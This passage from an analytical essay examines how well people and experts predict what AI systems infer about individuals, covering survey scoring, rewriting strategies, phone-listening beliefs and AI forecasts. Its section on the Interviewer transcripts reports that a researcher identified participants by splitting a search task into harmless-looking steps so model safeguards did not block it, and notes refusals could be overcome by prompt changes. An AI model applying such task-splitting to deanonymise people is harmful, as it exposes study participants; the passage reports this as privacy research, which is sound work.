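A score of 48% against 40% for guessing looks like slight competence. But it takes no account of false alarms, so a participant who marked every attribute as likely would have scored 100%. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated a weighted score as well. Half of it came from the inferable attribute and the other half from the seven that were not inferable:

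weighted score = ½ × (*H* + *R*)

Here *H* is the hit rate, the share of inferable attributes that participants marked as likely. *R* is the share of the other attributes that they correctly rejected. The average weighted score was 0.58, which the researchers compare with 0.40 for random answers.

Comparing the score of 0.58 with the 0.40 expected from random answers is too generous. Random answers score that low because one in five is "neutral" and counts as wrong. A participant who said yes to everything, or no to everything, would have scored 0.50 without exercising any judgement, and 0.58 is only modestly better.

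The two averages also let us work out roughly how often participants raised false alarms. Rearranging the formula gives:

*R* = 2 × 0.58 − 0.48 = 0.68

Participants correctly rejected 68% of the attributes that were not inferable. The remaining 32% were either false alarms or neutral answers, so the false-alarm rate, *F*, was at most 32%.

Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, combines the two rates into a measure of discrimination called d′ ("d-prime"):

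d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means that someone says yes equally often whether or not an attribute is inferable. For the survey as a whole:

d′ = z(0.48) − z(0.32) = −0.05 − (−0.47) = 0.42

Given one attribute that can be inferred and one that cannot, someone with this score would correctly pick the inferable one about 62% of the time. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, because neutral answers were not false alarms and because averaging over people who differ in how readily they say yes tends to lower d′.

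The table compares the survey with three imaginary participants. The second-to-last column shows how many of the eight attributes each would mark as likely for a typical comment.

| Participant | Hits | False alarms | Attributes marked per comment | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary: doubts nearly every inference | 20% | 5% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Imaginary: believes nearly every inference | 90% | 80% | 6.5 | 0.4 |
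| Imaginary: judges well | 90% | 10% | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Survey average, if nobody answered "neutral" | 48% | 32% | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| Survey average, if 10% of answers on non-inferable attributes were "neutral" | 48% | 22% | 2.0 | 0.7 |

The survey participants' main problem was that they couldn't tell which inferences were possible. They missed about half of the inferable attributes, yet marked up to 2.7 attributes per comment when the dataset counted only one. As few as 18% of their marks may have been correct, compared with 12.5% for marks placed blindly. If they had simply underestimated AI, the results would look like the first row, with few hits and very few false alarms. Becoming more suspicious of everything would have raised both their hits and their false alarms.

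The survey itself probably caused some of the false alarms. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people who know some attributes are inferable will look for patterns and mark too many. In everyday use, few people think about what an AI system could infer from a message. This may be why the voice survey seems to point to underestimation and the prediction test doesn't.

### Who decides what is inferable

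All these scores depend on the answer key, and some of the "wrong" answers look right. The forum comment about driving people around begins "Turning 30", but the correct answer was occupation, so participants who thought a chatbot could work out the writer's age lost credit. Age was the most common wrong answer for the four occupation comments. Wang and colleagues found this hard to explain, but at least one of those comments practically states the writer's age.

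Another comment in the survey reads "Totally picked up photography after countless travel snaps by my wife!" The key lists relationship status. Most people with a wife are men, so a model could make a very good guess at the writer's sex too.

The answer key also includes inferences that a sensible person might reject. One comment says only "Finally mastered sorting laundry correctly!", and the answer is that the writer is single, though many married people are bad at laundry too. The answer is correct because a language model wrote the comment while playing a single person, which reveals more about the model's stereotypes than about real people who write such things. A participant who thought the comment revealed nothing about the writer was counted as underestimating AI.

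*The Personalization Mirage* (2026) reports that when 12 models wrote personalised content from a few facts about a user, between 35% and 49% of each model's claims about the user went beyond the evidence. A model's claim about an attribute is therefore not enough to show that the attribute can be inferred. A sound answer key would require a system to be right about real people more often than it would be by always giving the most common answer. If 45% of forum users are single, a system that labels users single whenever they joke about laundry has to be right clearly more than 45% of the time.

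A stronger model could also change the answer key. In Staab and colleagues' Reddit study, human readers needed the name of the forum, such as one devoted to Houston, to work out 51 of the labels. GPT-4 inferred many of these from the text alone. Larger models were also more accurate.

The effect on people's scores could be large. Suppose a new model could infer one more attribute from every comment in the survey, and participants' answers stayed the same:

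- If participants had marked the extra attribute 57% of the time, the highest rate for any wrong answer, their hit rate would rise to about 53% and false alarms would fall to 28%. The d′ would go up from 0.42 to 0.65.
- If they had marked it only 5% of the time, the lowest rate, hits would fall to about 27% and false alarms would rise to 37%. The d′ would be −0.28, which is worse than guessing.

These are extreme cases, but they show that a score can improve or drop sharply without anyone changing their mind. Researchers who want to compare surveys from different years should publish the individual answers, so that others can rescore them with a new answer key.

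### Removing the clue

Wang and colleagues then told participants which attribute each comment revealed. About 28% of participants were not at all concerned about any of the four comments they saw, and 44% were at least slightly concerned about all four. The comments weren't about the participants' own lives, so these figures may understate how concerned people would be about their own messages.

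The researchers also asked participants to rewrite each comment so that it kept its meaning but a model could no longer infer the attribute, then ran the inference again on the new version. This tests a different skill from prediction, because participants knew what the comment gave away and only had to find and remove the clue.

Participants blocked the inference in 28% of cases, while ChatGPT, given the same information and a simple instruction, blocked it in 50%. The researchers also tested Rescriber, a tool that finds and replaces explicit personal details. It found something to change in 78% of the comments. In those comments, it blocked 24% of inferences when it used placeholders and 12% when it used more general wording. These percentages match 6 and 3 of 25 comments, so Rescriber protected at most about a fifth of the full set of 32. Its designers did not build it to stop inference,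 and someone who relied on it for that would get little protection.

Small differences in wording decided whether a rewrite worked. One comment said that an MBA had opened doors "career-wise & personally". One participant hid the qualification by changing "MBA" to "my degree". Another deleted "career-wise" but left "MBA", so the qualification was still visible. ChatGPT sometimes left clues in too. It changed the name of a Munich palace, the Residenz, to "a famous palace" but kept the references to an executed monarch and ornate halls, and the model still inferred Munich. A participant hid the location by changing the palace to a local spot for ghost stories and the monarch to a man.

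To see which strategies helped, the researchers classified 124 of the rewrites, some of which used more than one strategy. They had deliberately picked similar numbers of successes and failures, so the success rates in this sample are higher than in the survey as a whole. The last column of the table roughly corrects for this by treating half of the sample as successes and scaling down the odds of success to fit the overall rate of 28%.

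| Strategy | Rewrites in the sample | Success in the sample | Estimated success among all rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 74 | 36.5% | 18% |
| Leaving words out | 41 | 63.4% | 40% |
| Using more general terms | 24 | 66.7% | 43% |
| Adding ambiguity | 14 | 71.4% | 49% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 12 | 58.3% | 35% |

Paraphrasing was the most popular strategy and clearly the worst, because it usually kept the clue in different words. The order of the other four is much less certain. Adding ambiguity ranked first, but with only 14 attempts, of which 10 succeeded.

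The table doesn't prove that paraphrasers would have done better with another strategy. As Wang and colleagues suggest, people probably chose to delete or generalise a phrase because they had already recognised it as the clue. Advice to "be more general" may not help someone who generalises the wrong phrase.

Some successful rewrites also lost much of the original meaning. The model inferred that one writer was 23 from a complaint that every hidden spot they found downtown was already on Instagram. A participant changed this to "People on social media know a lot of places", which blocked the inference but lost the joke and most of the meaning. The researchers measured similarity with software that compares the words of two texts, and most rewrites scored above 0.9 out of 1. A high score evidently doesn't guarantee that the writer would still want to post the result. Participants' rewrites,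 whether or not they worked, were also less similar to the originals than ChatGPT's, so people lost more of the meaning and got less protection.

A successful rewrite had to defeat only the model that the researchers used, and a stronger one might still pick up a weaker clue.

### How few predictions anyone has scored

Wang and colleagues describe their survey as the first systematic test of whether people can predict which personal attributes a language model will infer from ordinary text. There seem to be no comparable tests for photographs, voice recordings or phone data. Kröger and colleagues cite and partly imitate earlier research on phones' motion sensors, which also found low awareness, but it too relied on people's own reports. The case that people both overestimate and underestimate AI therefore depends largely on 240 people's answers about 32 artificial comments.

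Existing methods could be adapted to produce better evidence. Monteiro et al. and Radway et al. both had participants' own data, and the participants could say whether each inference was right. If the researchers had asked participants to predict what the systems could infer before revealing any inferences, and had included attributes the systems tried and failed to infer, they could have counted misses and false alarms about people's real lives. They could then have checked whether participants who were surprised by a correct inference had predicted wrongly.

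At the end of their survey, Wang and colleagues asked participants whether they had already known that a chatbot could work out personal information they hadn't shared. Comparing their answers with their prediction scores would show whether people who say they knew about inference are any better at recognising it.

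## Explaining why people guess wrong

A general tendency to underrate computers would explain the misses in Wang and colleagues' survey, but not the false alarms. At least five other explanations are possible, and several could apply to the same person. Some are based on interviews, and others on experiments in which people predicted something else, such as which maths problems a chatbot would solve. Nobody seems to have tested whether any of these explanations predicts who will misjudge attribute inference.

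### Old ideas of how companies work

In the summer of 2015, Warshaw and colleagues interviewed 21 adults in the San Francisco Bay Area who had finished high school but held no further degree. They asked each person to think about what they would do online that day and what companies would try to figure out from it. The researchers labelled the beliefs in each transcript and looked for ones that tended to occur together. Nineteen participants fell into two clusters, and people in one held few or none of the beliefs that defined the other. The remaining two thought companies could not or would not collect data about individuals.

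The eight people in the "market research" cluster thought that companies learn about customers by asking them questions or looking them up in public records. They believed an employee then draws a common-sense conclusion from facts such as age or ethnicity, which they called stereotyping and thought was wrong. They accepted that a company might guess someone's tastes from their demographics, but many doubted that it could guess demographics from tastes. One asked, "How could you figure out me by the things I look at?" Several assumed that if they left a question blank, the company would never learn the answer.

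The 11 people in the "data mining" cluster knew that companies record what users click, buy and watch, and that computers process the results. But they often expected only straightforward conclusions, such as recommending videos similar to ones they had watched. They also had misconceptions, such as one man's belief that companies could not collect data about him unless he was signed in.

If these beliefs guide people's predictions, someone in the first cluster should miss nearly everything a system infers from behaviour or casual remarks, while someone in the second should miss only the less obvious inferences. The interviews also suggest a source of false alarms. Everyone in the first cluster and several in the second thought that human employees make or check each inference. Warshaw and colleagues suggest that imagining a team of detectives may be partly why some participants thought there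 was no limit to what companies could learn.

The interviews show that people hold these beliefs, but not how common they are or whether they cause errors. The sample was small and local, and it included no college graduates for comparison. Almost all participants with household incomes above $45,000 were in the data mining cluster, so the split may partly reflect differences in income.

The interviews also predate chatbots. People have since developed folk theories about chatbots, which are informal explanations they use to make sense of the technology. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that people who repeat slogans such as "just autocomplete" mistake a real feature of these systems for the whole. Models do learn by predicting the next word, but we can't work out from that which tasks a finished product can do. Another misconception is that models only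 repeat their training data. Anyone who believes this should expect a chatbot to know nothing about a person missing from that data, and to infer nothing from what the person types. Lin's argument is conceptual, and he did not test whether people who repeat the slogans make worse predictions.

### What a person could work out

Warshaw and colleagues asked how a company might infer something a user had kept private, such as their religion. "I think they could, 'cause I could," one woman replied. She was judging the company's ability by her own.

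This explanation has experimental support, although not for inferences about people. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave 414 school maths problems to both people and ChatGPT 3.5. People got 67% right and ChatGPT 82%, but how hard people found a problem barely predicted whether ChatGPT would solve it. The researchers then asked 222 participants to predict a random person's performance and 911 to predict ChatGPT's. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate of a person's chances by 6.5 points and of ChatGPT's by 3.2. They seem to have realised that ChatGPT differed from people, but underestimated how much. The model is now obsolete, but the finding is about people's expectations.

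In a second experiment, current and expecting parents saw useless answers from a parenting-advice chatbot. Some answers were mistakes that a person might make, and others were bizarre. For example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one or, just as uselessly, a recommendation for baby food. Later, 49% of those who saw the more reasonable errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones. Similarly, a user whose chatbot makes one absurd guess about their family may decide that it can't infer much about anyone.

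People also have to generalise from the few answers they see. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks. When they paired questions at random, most people didn't change their estimate. They calculated that a wrong answer would change someone's mind 46% of the time and a right answer 32%.

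Someone who sees a chatbot work out their city may therefore learn nothing about whether it can work out their income. But *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. To reconcile the two findings, Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people generalise between abilities that seem related, such as maths and physics, but not between ones that seem unrelated, such as maths and literature. If they are right, we should expect false alarms when two inferences seem to need the same skill and misses when they seem to need different ones.

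Vafa and colleagues also found signs of overconfidence. They used the collected judgements to estimate how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight models. GPT-4 matched best if people used a model whenever they thought it more likely than not to be right, but worst if they required 99% confidence. At that threshold it scored 0.379, against 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model. The gap is small, and the expectations came from software trained on people's answers, so this is only modest evidence that an impressive model leads people to expect too much.

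The idea that people judge AI by what a human could infer fits the voice survey, in which people were more aware that a recording can reveal a speaker's age and gender than that it can reveal their health. It fits the forum comments less well. Human reviewers had checked what those comments revealed, so a careful reader could have found many of the clues that participants missed. Participants may have been judging by what they themselves noticed, and people who overlook a clue are unlikely to expect a chatbot to use it. Researchers could test this by asking participants to guess the attribute before they predict whether a chatbot could.

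### Watching for names and missing weak clues

Most participants in Warshaw and colleagues' study thought that each inference rests on one strong, obvious link between two facts. For example, a person says they like riding bikes, and the company shows them bikes. Nobody in the market research cluster mentioned combining several pieces of evidence. But a system can combine clues that mean little on their own, as with the taxi driver.

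Privacy tools such as Rescriber, which look for explicit details, may encourage people to overlook weak clues. Someone who removes everything the tool highlights may reasonably think the message is safe. Monteiro and colleagues add that the information a user reveals can build up over repeated use.

If this explanation is right, people's errors should grow with the amount of material. A user might judge correctly that each of 50 messages is harmless, but be wrong to think that all 50 together are harmless. So far, the only direct evidence that people overlook weak clues comes from interviews. Wang and colleagues' participants judged one short comment at a time, so their misses can't have come from failing to combine clues across many messages. A better test would be to show people one, 10 and 50 messages by the same writer, and compare how fast their estimates of the model's accuracy rise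 with how fast its actual accuracy rises.

### Blaming the microphone

When a system guesses accurately, people may credit something other than inference. The best-known example is the belief that phones listen to conversations to choose ads. In *My phone must be listening!*, Segijn, Strycharz and colleagues (2025) asked 886 people in spring 2023 how likely various explanations were for an ad that seemed to relate to an earlier offline conversation. Listening seemed at least somewhat likely to 72% of American, 55.8% of Dutch and 57.1% of Polish respondents.

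But the same people also found other explanations plausible. The table gives their average ratings, where a higher number means more likely.

| Explanation for the ad | US | Netherlands | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phone or other device was listening | 4.69 | 4.02 | 4.23 |
| The conversation made the ad more noticeable | 5.04 | 4.58 | 4.12 |
| Online data about the person's interests | 4.99 | 4.79 | 4.26 |
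| Earlier searches or shopping | 4.98 | 4.97 | 4.58 |
| Coincidence | 3.81 | 3.84 | 3.51 |

In all three countries, people rated their earlier searches or shopping as a more likely explanation than listening. Their answers also depended on the question format. Before showing the list, the researchers asked people to explain such ads in their own words. Among the 233 Americans who said they had received one, 47.2% mentioned listening and 21% mentioned data. The corresponding figures for listening were 20.2% in the Netherlands and 27.6% in Poland. The listening figures may be too low, because many vaguer answers hinted at listening without mentioning it. Even so, people who agree that a phone might be listening can clearly have other explanations too.

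The technical case against the idea that phones listen to us is reasonable but incomplete. A column in The New World estimates that a phone streaming continuous audio would use about 5 GB of data a month, which would show up in traffic analysis and never has. This is strong evidence against constant streaming, but weaker evidence against a phone that converts speech to text and sends only the words, since 16,000 words a day comes to about 3 MB a month. Segijn and colleagues accept that listening is technically possible, but note that companies have denied using microphones for commercial purposes without consent.

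Cox Media Group did claim to listen through people's devices. It sold local businesses an advertising service called Active Listening, and its website once read "It's True. Your Devices Are Listening to You", according to Quartz (2026). IBTimes UK's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group $880,000* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission alleged the service collected no voice data. The settlement became final in August 2026, according to The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026). What looked like the best evidence for the belief therefore no longer supports it. The marketing probably did little to create the beliefs in the survey, though, because Cox only began selling the service in the year of the survey.

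Coincidence can explain more than people expect. Americans who had noticed ads that matched a recent conversation reported, on average, about four or five in the past year. Someone who sees 50 ads a day sees about 18,000 a year, so each ad would need only a one in 4,000 chance of matching to produce that many. Inference from browsing and shopping raises that chance, since people tend to talk about the things they look up.

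A person who thinks an ad was accurate because their phone's microphone was listening overestimates what the phone records and may underestimate what a company can infer without it. They might lower their voice near the phone but keep typing as usual. Their belief would produce false alarms about speech and misses about text, but the survey didn't ask people to predict inferences, so the link between the belief and these errors is only a guess.

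### Expecting one familiar cause

The best experimental evidence on how people predict algorithms comes from social media feeds. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, gave 1,250 people a feed of political posts sorted by one of 25 algorithms. Participants studied the feed, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, a task where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

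The researchers expected people to succeed only if an algorithm met three conditions. The concept behind it had to come easily to mind and form a single idea, and people had to apply that concept the same way the algorithm did. Participants averaged 85% on algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% on the rest. The software's complexity mattered much less. People could predict a ranking by severe toxicity, which relied on a complex language-processing model, but did little better than chance with a simple count of commas.

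People seem to have guessed wrong more because of familiarity than because they oversimplified. When the algorithm ignored likes, replies and other signs of engagement, 44% of participants still thought that it used them, probably because social media displays these counts under every post. Wrong mental models included only one feature about as often (49%) as participants' models did overall (52%), and many were wrong because they included irrelevant features.

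Applied to attribute inference, the theory predicts that people will do well with a comment that mentions "my wife", because the phrase is a familiar clue with an agreed meaning. It also predicts that they will miss "hook turn" as a clue to Melbourne unless they know the term, and that they will raise false alarms when a familiar clue suggests the wrong attribute. A possible example of a false alarm is that participants in Wang and colleagues' study often marked a writer's current location when the comment revealed their place of birth.

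The third condition comes close to restating the result, because people who apply a concept as the algorithm does will predict it well. But the researchers classified the algorithms and registered their hypothesis in advance, so the results could have contradicted it. A bigger limitation is that ranking political posts is a different task from judging what a comment reveals about its writer. Some of the algorithms that failed the conditions were also quite contrived, as Popowski and colleagues acknowledge.

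### Why use does not correct the error

Wang and colleagues found no link between how often people used chatbots and how well they predicted what chatbots can infer. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues, from theory, that feedback can never fully remove misperceptions of what AI can do. That may be too pessimistic, because Popowski and colleagues' participants learned to predict some algorithms within a 20-minute session, though they got clear feedback after every practice question.

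Users of real systems rarely get such feedback, because they don't see most of the inferences made about them. One of Warshaw and colleagues' participants believed that companies ignored his age in their recommendations, since few websites had shown him anything aimed at his age group. But a company could have inferred his age and used it in ways he would never notice. People do learn from results they can see. Another participant "liked" a novelty song, got a run of poor recommendations, and became more careful about what she liked.

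People can see a system's result without seeing how the system reached it. An accurate ad is consistent with both listening and inference, so each new one can strengthen either belief. In all three countries, people who noticed such ads more often were also more likely to believe in listening, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.32. This could also be because believers pay more attention to the ads. Being comfortable with technology made no significant difference.

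Experience can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Warshaw and colleagues describe earlier studies by Kulesza and colleagues, who found that letting people correct a recommender system did not in itself improve their understanding of it. Without structured instruction beforehand, people grew more confident in mistaken mental models. Similarly, in Warshaw and colleagues' own interviews, the data mining cluster knew more about tracking and spoke more confidently, including about things they had wrong. The most confident participants often resisted the researchers' attempts to correct them.

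When a theory fails, people often add to it instead of dropping it. More than 50 of Popowski and colleagues' participants described adding features after practice questions had disproved their first idea. One participant eventually listed views, retweets, the date and whether the post was about Trump or Biden, but didn't say how the algorithm combined them. A theory like that is hard to disprove, because some combination of the features will fit almost any result.

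Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether a longer run of feedback would help. Over 60 rounds, 117 participants assigned maths problems to either a human or an AI and saw whether their choice succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard ones. Some participants worked with a human-like AI that had a name and appeared to type its answers, while others worked with one presented as a "black box". At the end, 34% of those with the human-like AI chose it for every problem, compared with 15% of those with the "black box".

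Bad luck probably explains some of these choices. About one in six people who tried each option 15 times on the easy problems would see the AI do better, even though humans were better at them overall. But both groups faced the same odds, so luck probably doesn't explain the difference between them. The human-like presentation seems to have encouraged people to assume that an AI that beats humans at hard problems also beats them at easy ones.

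First impressions can also persist after people use a model. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people work with one of six language models after reading a description that was accurate, too flattering or too modest. Before starting, those who had read the flattering version rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for the modest version. After three tasks, the gap was smaller but still present. Changes in people's ratings were related to whether the model had met their expectations, but not significantly related to the quality of what they had produced with it.

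That second finding is less secure than the first. Another language model graded the work, and its scores correlated only weakly with those of human raters (about 0.3), so the study could easily have missed a real effect of quality. Participants rated how useful and intelligent the model seemed, rather than predicting what it could do. They also used it for only one session, which may be too short for experience to overcome a sales pitch.

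## Checking whether experts judge better

Leaving the judging to experts seems sensible because ordinary users get little feedback on their guesses, but different experts know very different things. A database engineer may never have wondered what can be inferred from a voice. A company that builds language models has to decide which data it can safely publish, while a forecaster predicts when AI will reach a certain score on a test.

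The type of evidence also differs between these groups. Technical staff have reported what they knew, companies have made decisions that outsiders can examine, and forecasters have given probabilities that researchers later scored. Combining these into one figure for "expert error" would be meaningless.

### People with technical jobs

Some people in the voice survey by Kröger and colleagues said they had "much" or "very much" professional experience in a technical field. The last column of the table shows the share of them who had been "not at all" or only "slightly" aware that an inference was possible, averaged over the eight kinds of inference in the survey.

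| Respondents | Number | Little or no awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 683 | 67.6% |
| Experienced in computer science | 120 | 49.4% |
| Experienced in IT security | 82 | 45.9% |
| Experienced in data mining | 60 | 43.1% |

Kröger and colleagues stress how low awareness was even among professionals, but their figures also show that experience helps. The figure for people without computer science experience is about 71%, some 22 points worse than for the 120 people with it. The differences among the three technical groups are too small to mean much with samples of this size, and the groups could overlap.

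Experience in data mining and experience in computer science were the only characteristics that predicted awareness of all three types of inference: demographics, temporary states, and lasting traits such as health and personality. The effect was modest. Each step up the scale of data-mining experience was associated with a quarter of a point more awareness of inferences about lasting traits, on a five-point scale. People with the most experience would therefore score about one point higher than people with none, roughly the difference between "slightly" and "somewhat" aware.

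These are still self-reports, and people who work in data mining have more reason than most to say they already knew. The answers also can't show whether technical staff overestimate what AI systems can infer.

### A company that published its interviews

On December 4, 2025, Anthropic (2025) introduced Interviewer, a tool in which its language model, Claude, conducts 10- to 15-minute text interviews. To test it, the company recruited 1,250 working people through crowdwork platforms, including 125 scientists and 125 people in creative professions, and interviewed them about how they used AI. It then put the transcripts online for other researchers to explore.

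Anthropic redacted certain details before releasing the transcripts. According to its announcement, every participant had given informed consent to the public release. But the script for the general workforce interviews also included the promise that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Li (2026) quotes this line in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* to show why participants might have expected anonymity. Li's tests, however, used the interviews with scientists, who may have read different wording.

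The scientists' interviews opened with a request to describe a recent research project from the initial idea to the final output. Few people will have done the same project, so an honest answer is hard to anonymise. Li used one model to pick out the 24 interviews that mentioned published work. A second model searched the web for matching publications and gave each one a confidence rating. Li repeated the search until it produced no new matches with the highest rating.

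Seven interviews had a match rated "very high", and Li accepted six of them after comparing the transcripts with the publications. The project in the seventh was probably still under review, although the model had found earlier papers by a very similar group of authors. Some of the six matches were theses, which have a single author. When a matched paper has several authors, the interviewee could be any of them, so Li did not necessarily learn all six names.

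Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Typing requests into ordinary chat products worked about as well. The models' safeguards didn't prevent any of this, because Li had broken the work into steps that looked harmless. Li also found that several participants had revealed their project bit by bit as Claude asked follow-up questions.

Lermen and colleagues then tried their own search agent on the same transcripts, without breaking up the task. They selected 33 scientists who had talked about past research, and the agent named 11 people. The researchers judged nine of the names correct and two wrong because the transcripts contradicted those two academics' public profiles. That is a precision of 82%, but with so few names, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 98%. Nobody has the real identities, so even the nine depend on the researchers'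 judgement.

In the other 22 cases, the agent either refused the task or gave no name. The nine may therefore understate what it could do, since Lermen and colleagues found elsewhere that small changes to a prompt could overcome refusals. The rate also depends heavily on the denominator, since nine is 27% of the 33 scientists they tried but 7% of all 125. Wen and Li's figure of 3.4% for real interviews appears to cover all 1,250 in the same release.

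Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release with examples and suggested that it take the transcripts down, at least temporarily, and ask participants for consent again. The company replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them to leave out identifying information if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It edited the dataset's description to clarify that the consent covered raw transcripts, but had done nothing more by January 8, 2026. A spokesperson quoted in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026) added that the company had not attributed any response to an individual, and that it follows rigorous de-identification procedures in studies where people expect anonymity.

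Anthropic may have wrongly thought that removing some details would protect the participants, or it may have known that readers could identify some of them and decided that consent was enough. The "courtesy" remark favours the second explanation, but the company made it after Li's warning. A pre-release estimate of how many participants a search agent could identify would settle the question, but there is no mention of one in the announcement or in the replies that Li describes.

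If Anthropic didn't foresee the matches, it misjudged what publicly available models could do, even though it builds such models itself. If it did foresee them, the promise in the workforce script was true only in the sense that Anthropic itself would not name anyone. A participant would need to know a good deal about search agents to realize that someone else might still identify them.

But this is one decision by one company. We can't infer from it how often AI developers misjudge such risks, because outsiders don't see the datasets that a company examines and decides to keep private. The attack also focused on interviews that were unusually easy to match. Li chose the scientists almost arbitrarily, but then kept only those who had mentioned a publication.

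Anthropic has since changed how it shares some data. It says it may publish de-identified responses from interviews completed since March 23, 2026, in line with the choices participants make during the session. That spring it also let three outside institutions study Claude usage through its privacy-preserving tool and carried out an extra privacy audit of the data it shared, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*. It is unclear whether Li's findings prompted these steps.

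### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasters write down a probability before the event, which leaves the kind of record that is missing from the Interviewer case. In 2022 a tournament collected predictions from 169 people. Some were specialists in AI or another relevant subject, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the 172 questions. The table shows the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

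| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

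Events with a 25% probability should happen a quarter of the time, so no single row proves a mistake. If the four results were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 500 by the specialists' figures. They aren't independent, because faster progress in language models raises every score at once. It is fairer to say that both groups made one big error, about the speed of AI progress, than four separate ones.

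The specialists were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but this may be due as much to enthusiasm for their subject as to insight. Climate specialists also expected more progress in their field than the superforecasters did, and this made their forecasts less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

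The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a three-year panel that regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and the public for new predictions (*Introducing LEAP*). In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

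The apparent error of five years comes from a set that, as a reader pointed out in a comment under the post, contained only 15 problems. The experts' 14% corresponds to about two of them, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Before that, the four leading models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. The experts' figure was certainly too low, but a difference of three problems is too small to show reliably by how much.

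Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, assessed his own forecasts along with other people's. He had been more optimistic than most of the panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. AI scored 94% by September. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one such problem in September 2026.

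Part of Todd's explanation is that he misread how test scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, because each roughly doubles the odds of a right answer. If the odds double every quarter, a score of 2% grows to about 40% after five quarters. A forecaster who saw the score go from 2% to 4% and kept adding two points a quarter would predict 12%.

Professional forecasters have also had to judge AI at their own job. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He thinks this was probably true then, but he had also suspected that language models were the wrong tool for the job, and he has changed his mind. (He now works with a company that makes AI forecasters.)

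Results from the forecasting site Metaculus support him. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems. The AI team was about 20 points behind in the second quarter of 2025 but only 0.26 points per question behind by summer 2026, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system, so the best people still have an edge. De Neufville therefore judged the systems of 2025 reasonably well but misjudged how quickly the gap would close.

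### Forecasts that were too high

Other forecasts from the same period expected too much in some areas. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress during 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, their predictions were about right on test scores overall, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI. One respondent wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that they had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue.

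The best-known detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted. They later revised this to about 75%. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also overestimated progress on this test, predicting a score of 88% by the end of the year, when it was 81%.

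Vague predictions are harder to grade. Lifland and Kokotajlo predicted that AI systems in 2025 would function "more like employees", and later rated that prediction as fairly accurate. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website with no named author, graded a similar prediction, that AI agents would join the workforce that year, as a miss. Of the five settled predictions on the site, four had failed, including one that radiologists would be obsolete. The one that came true was the Olympiad gold medal, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. But the site aims to collect the "loudest" predictions, and people who want attention don't usually predict slow progress, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about experts in general.

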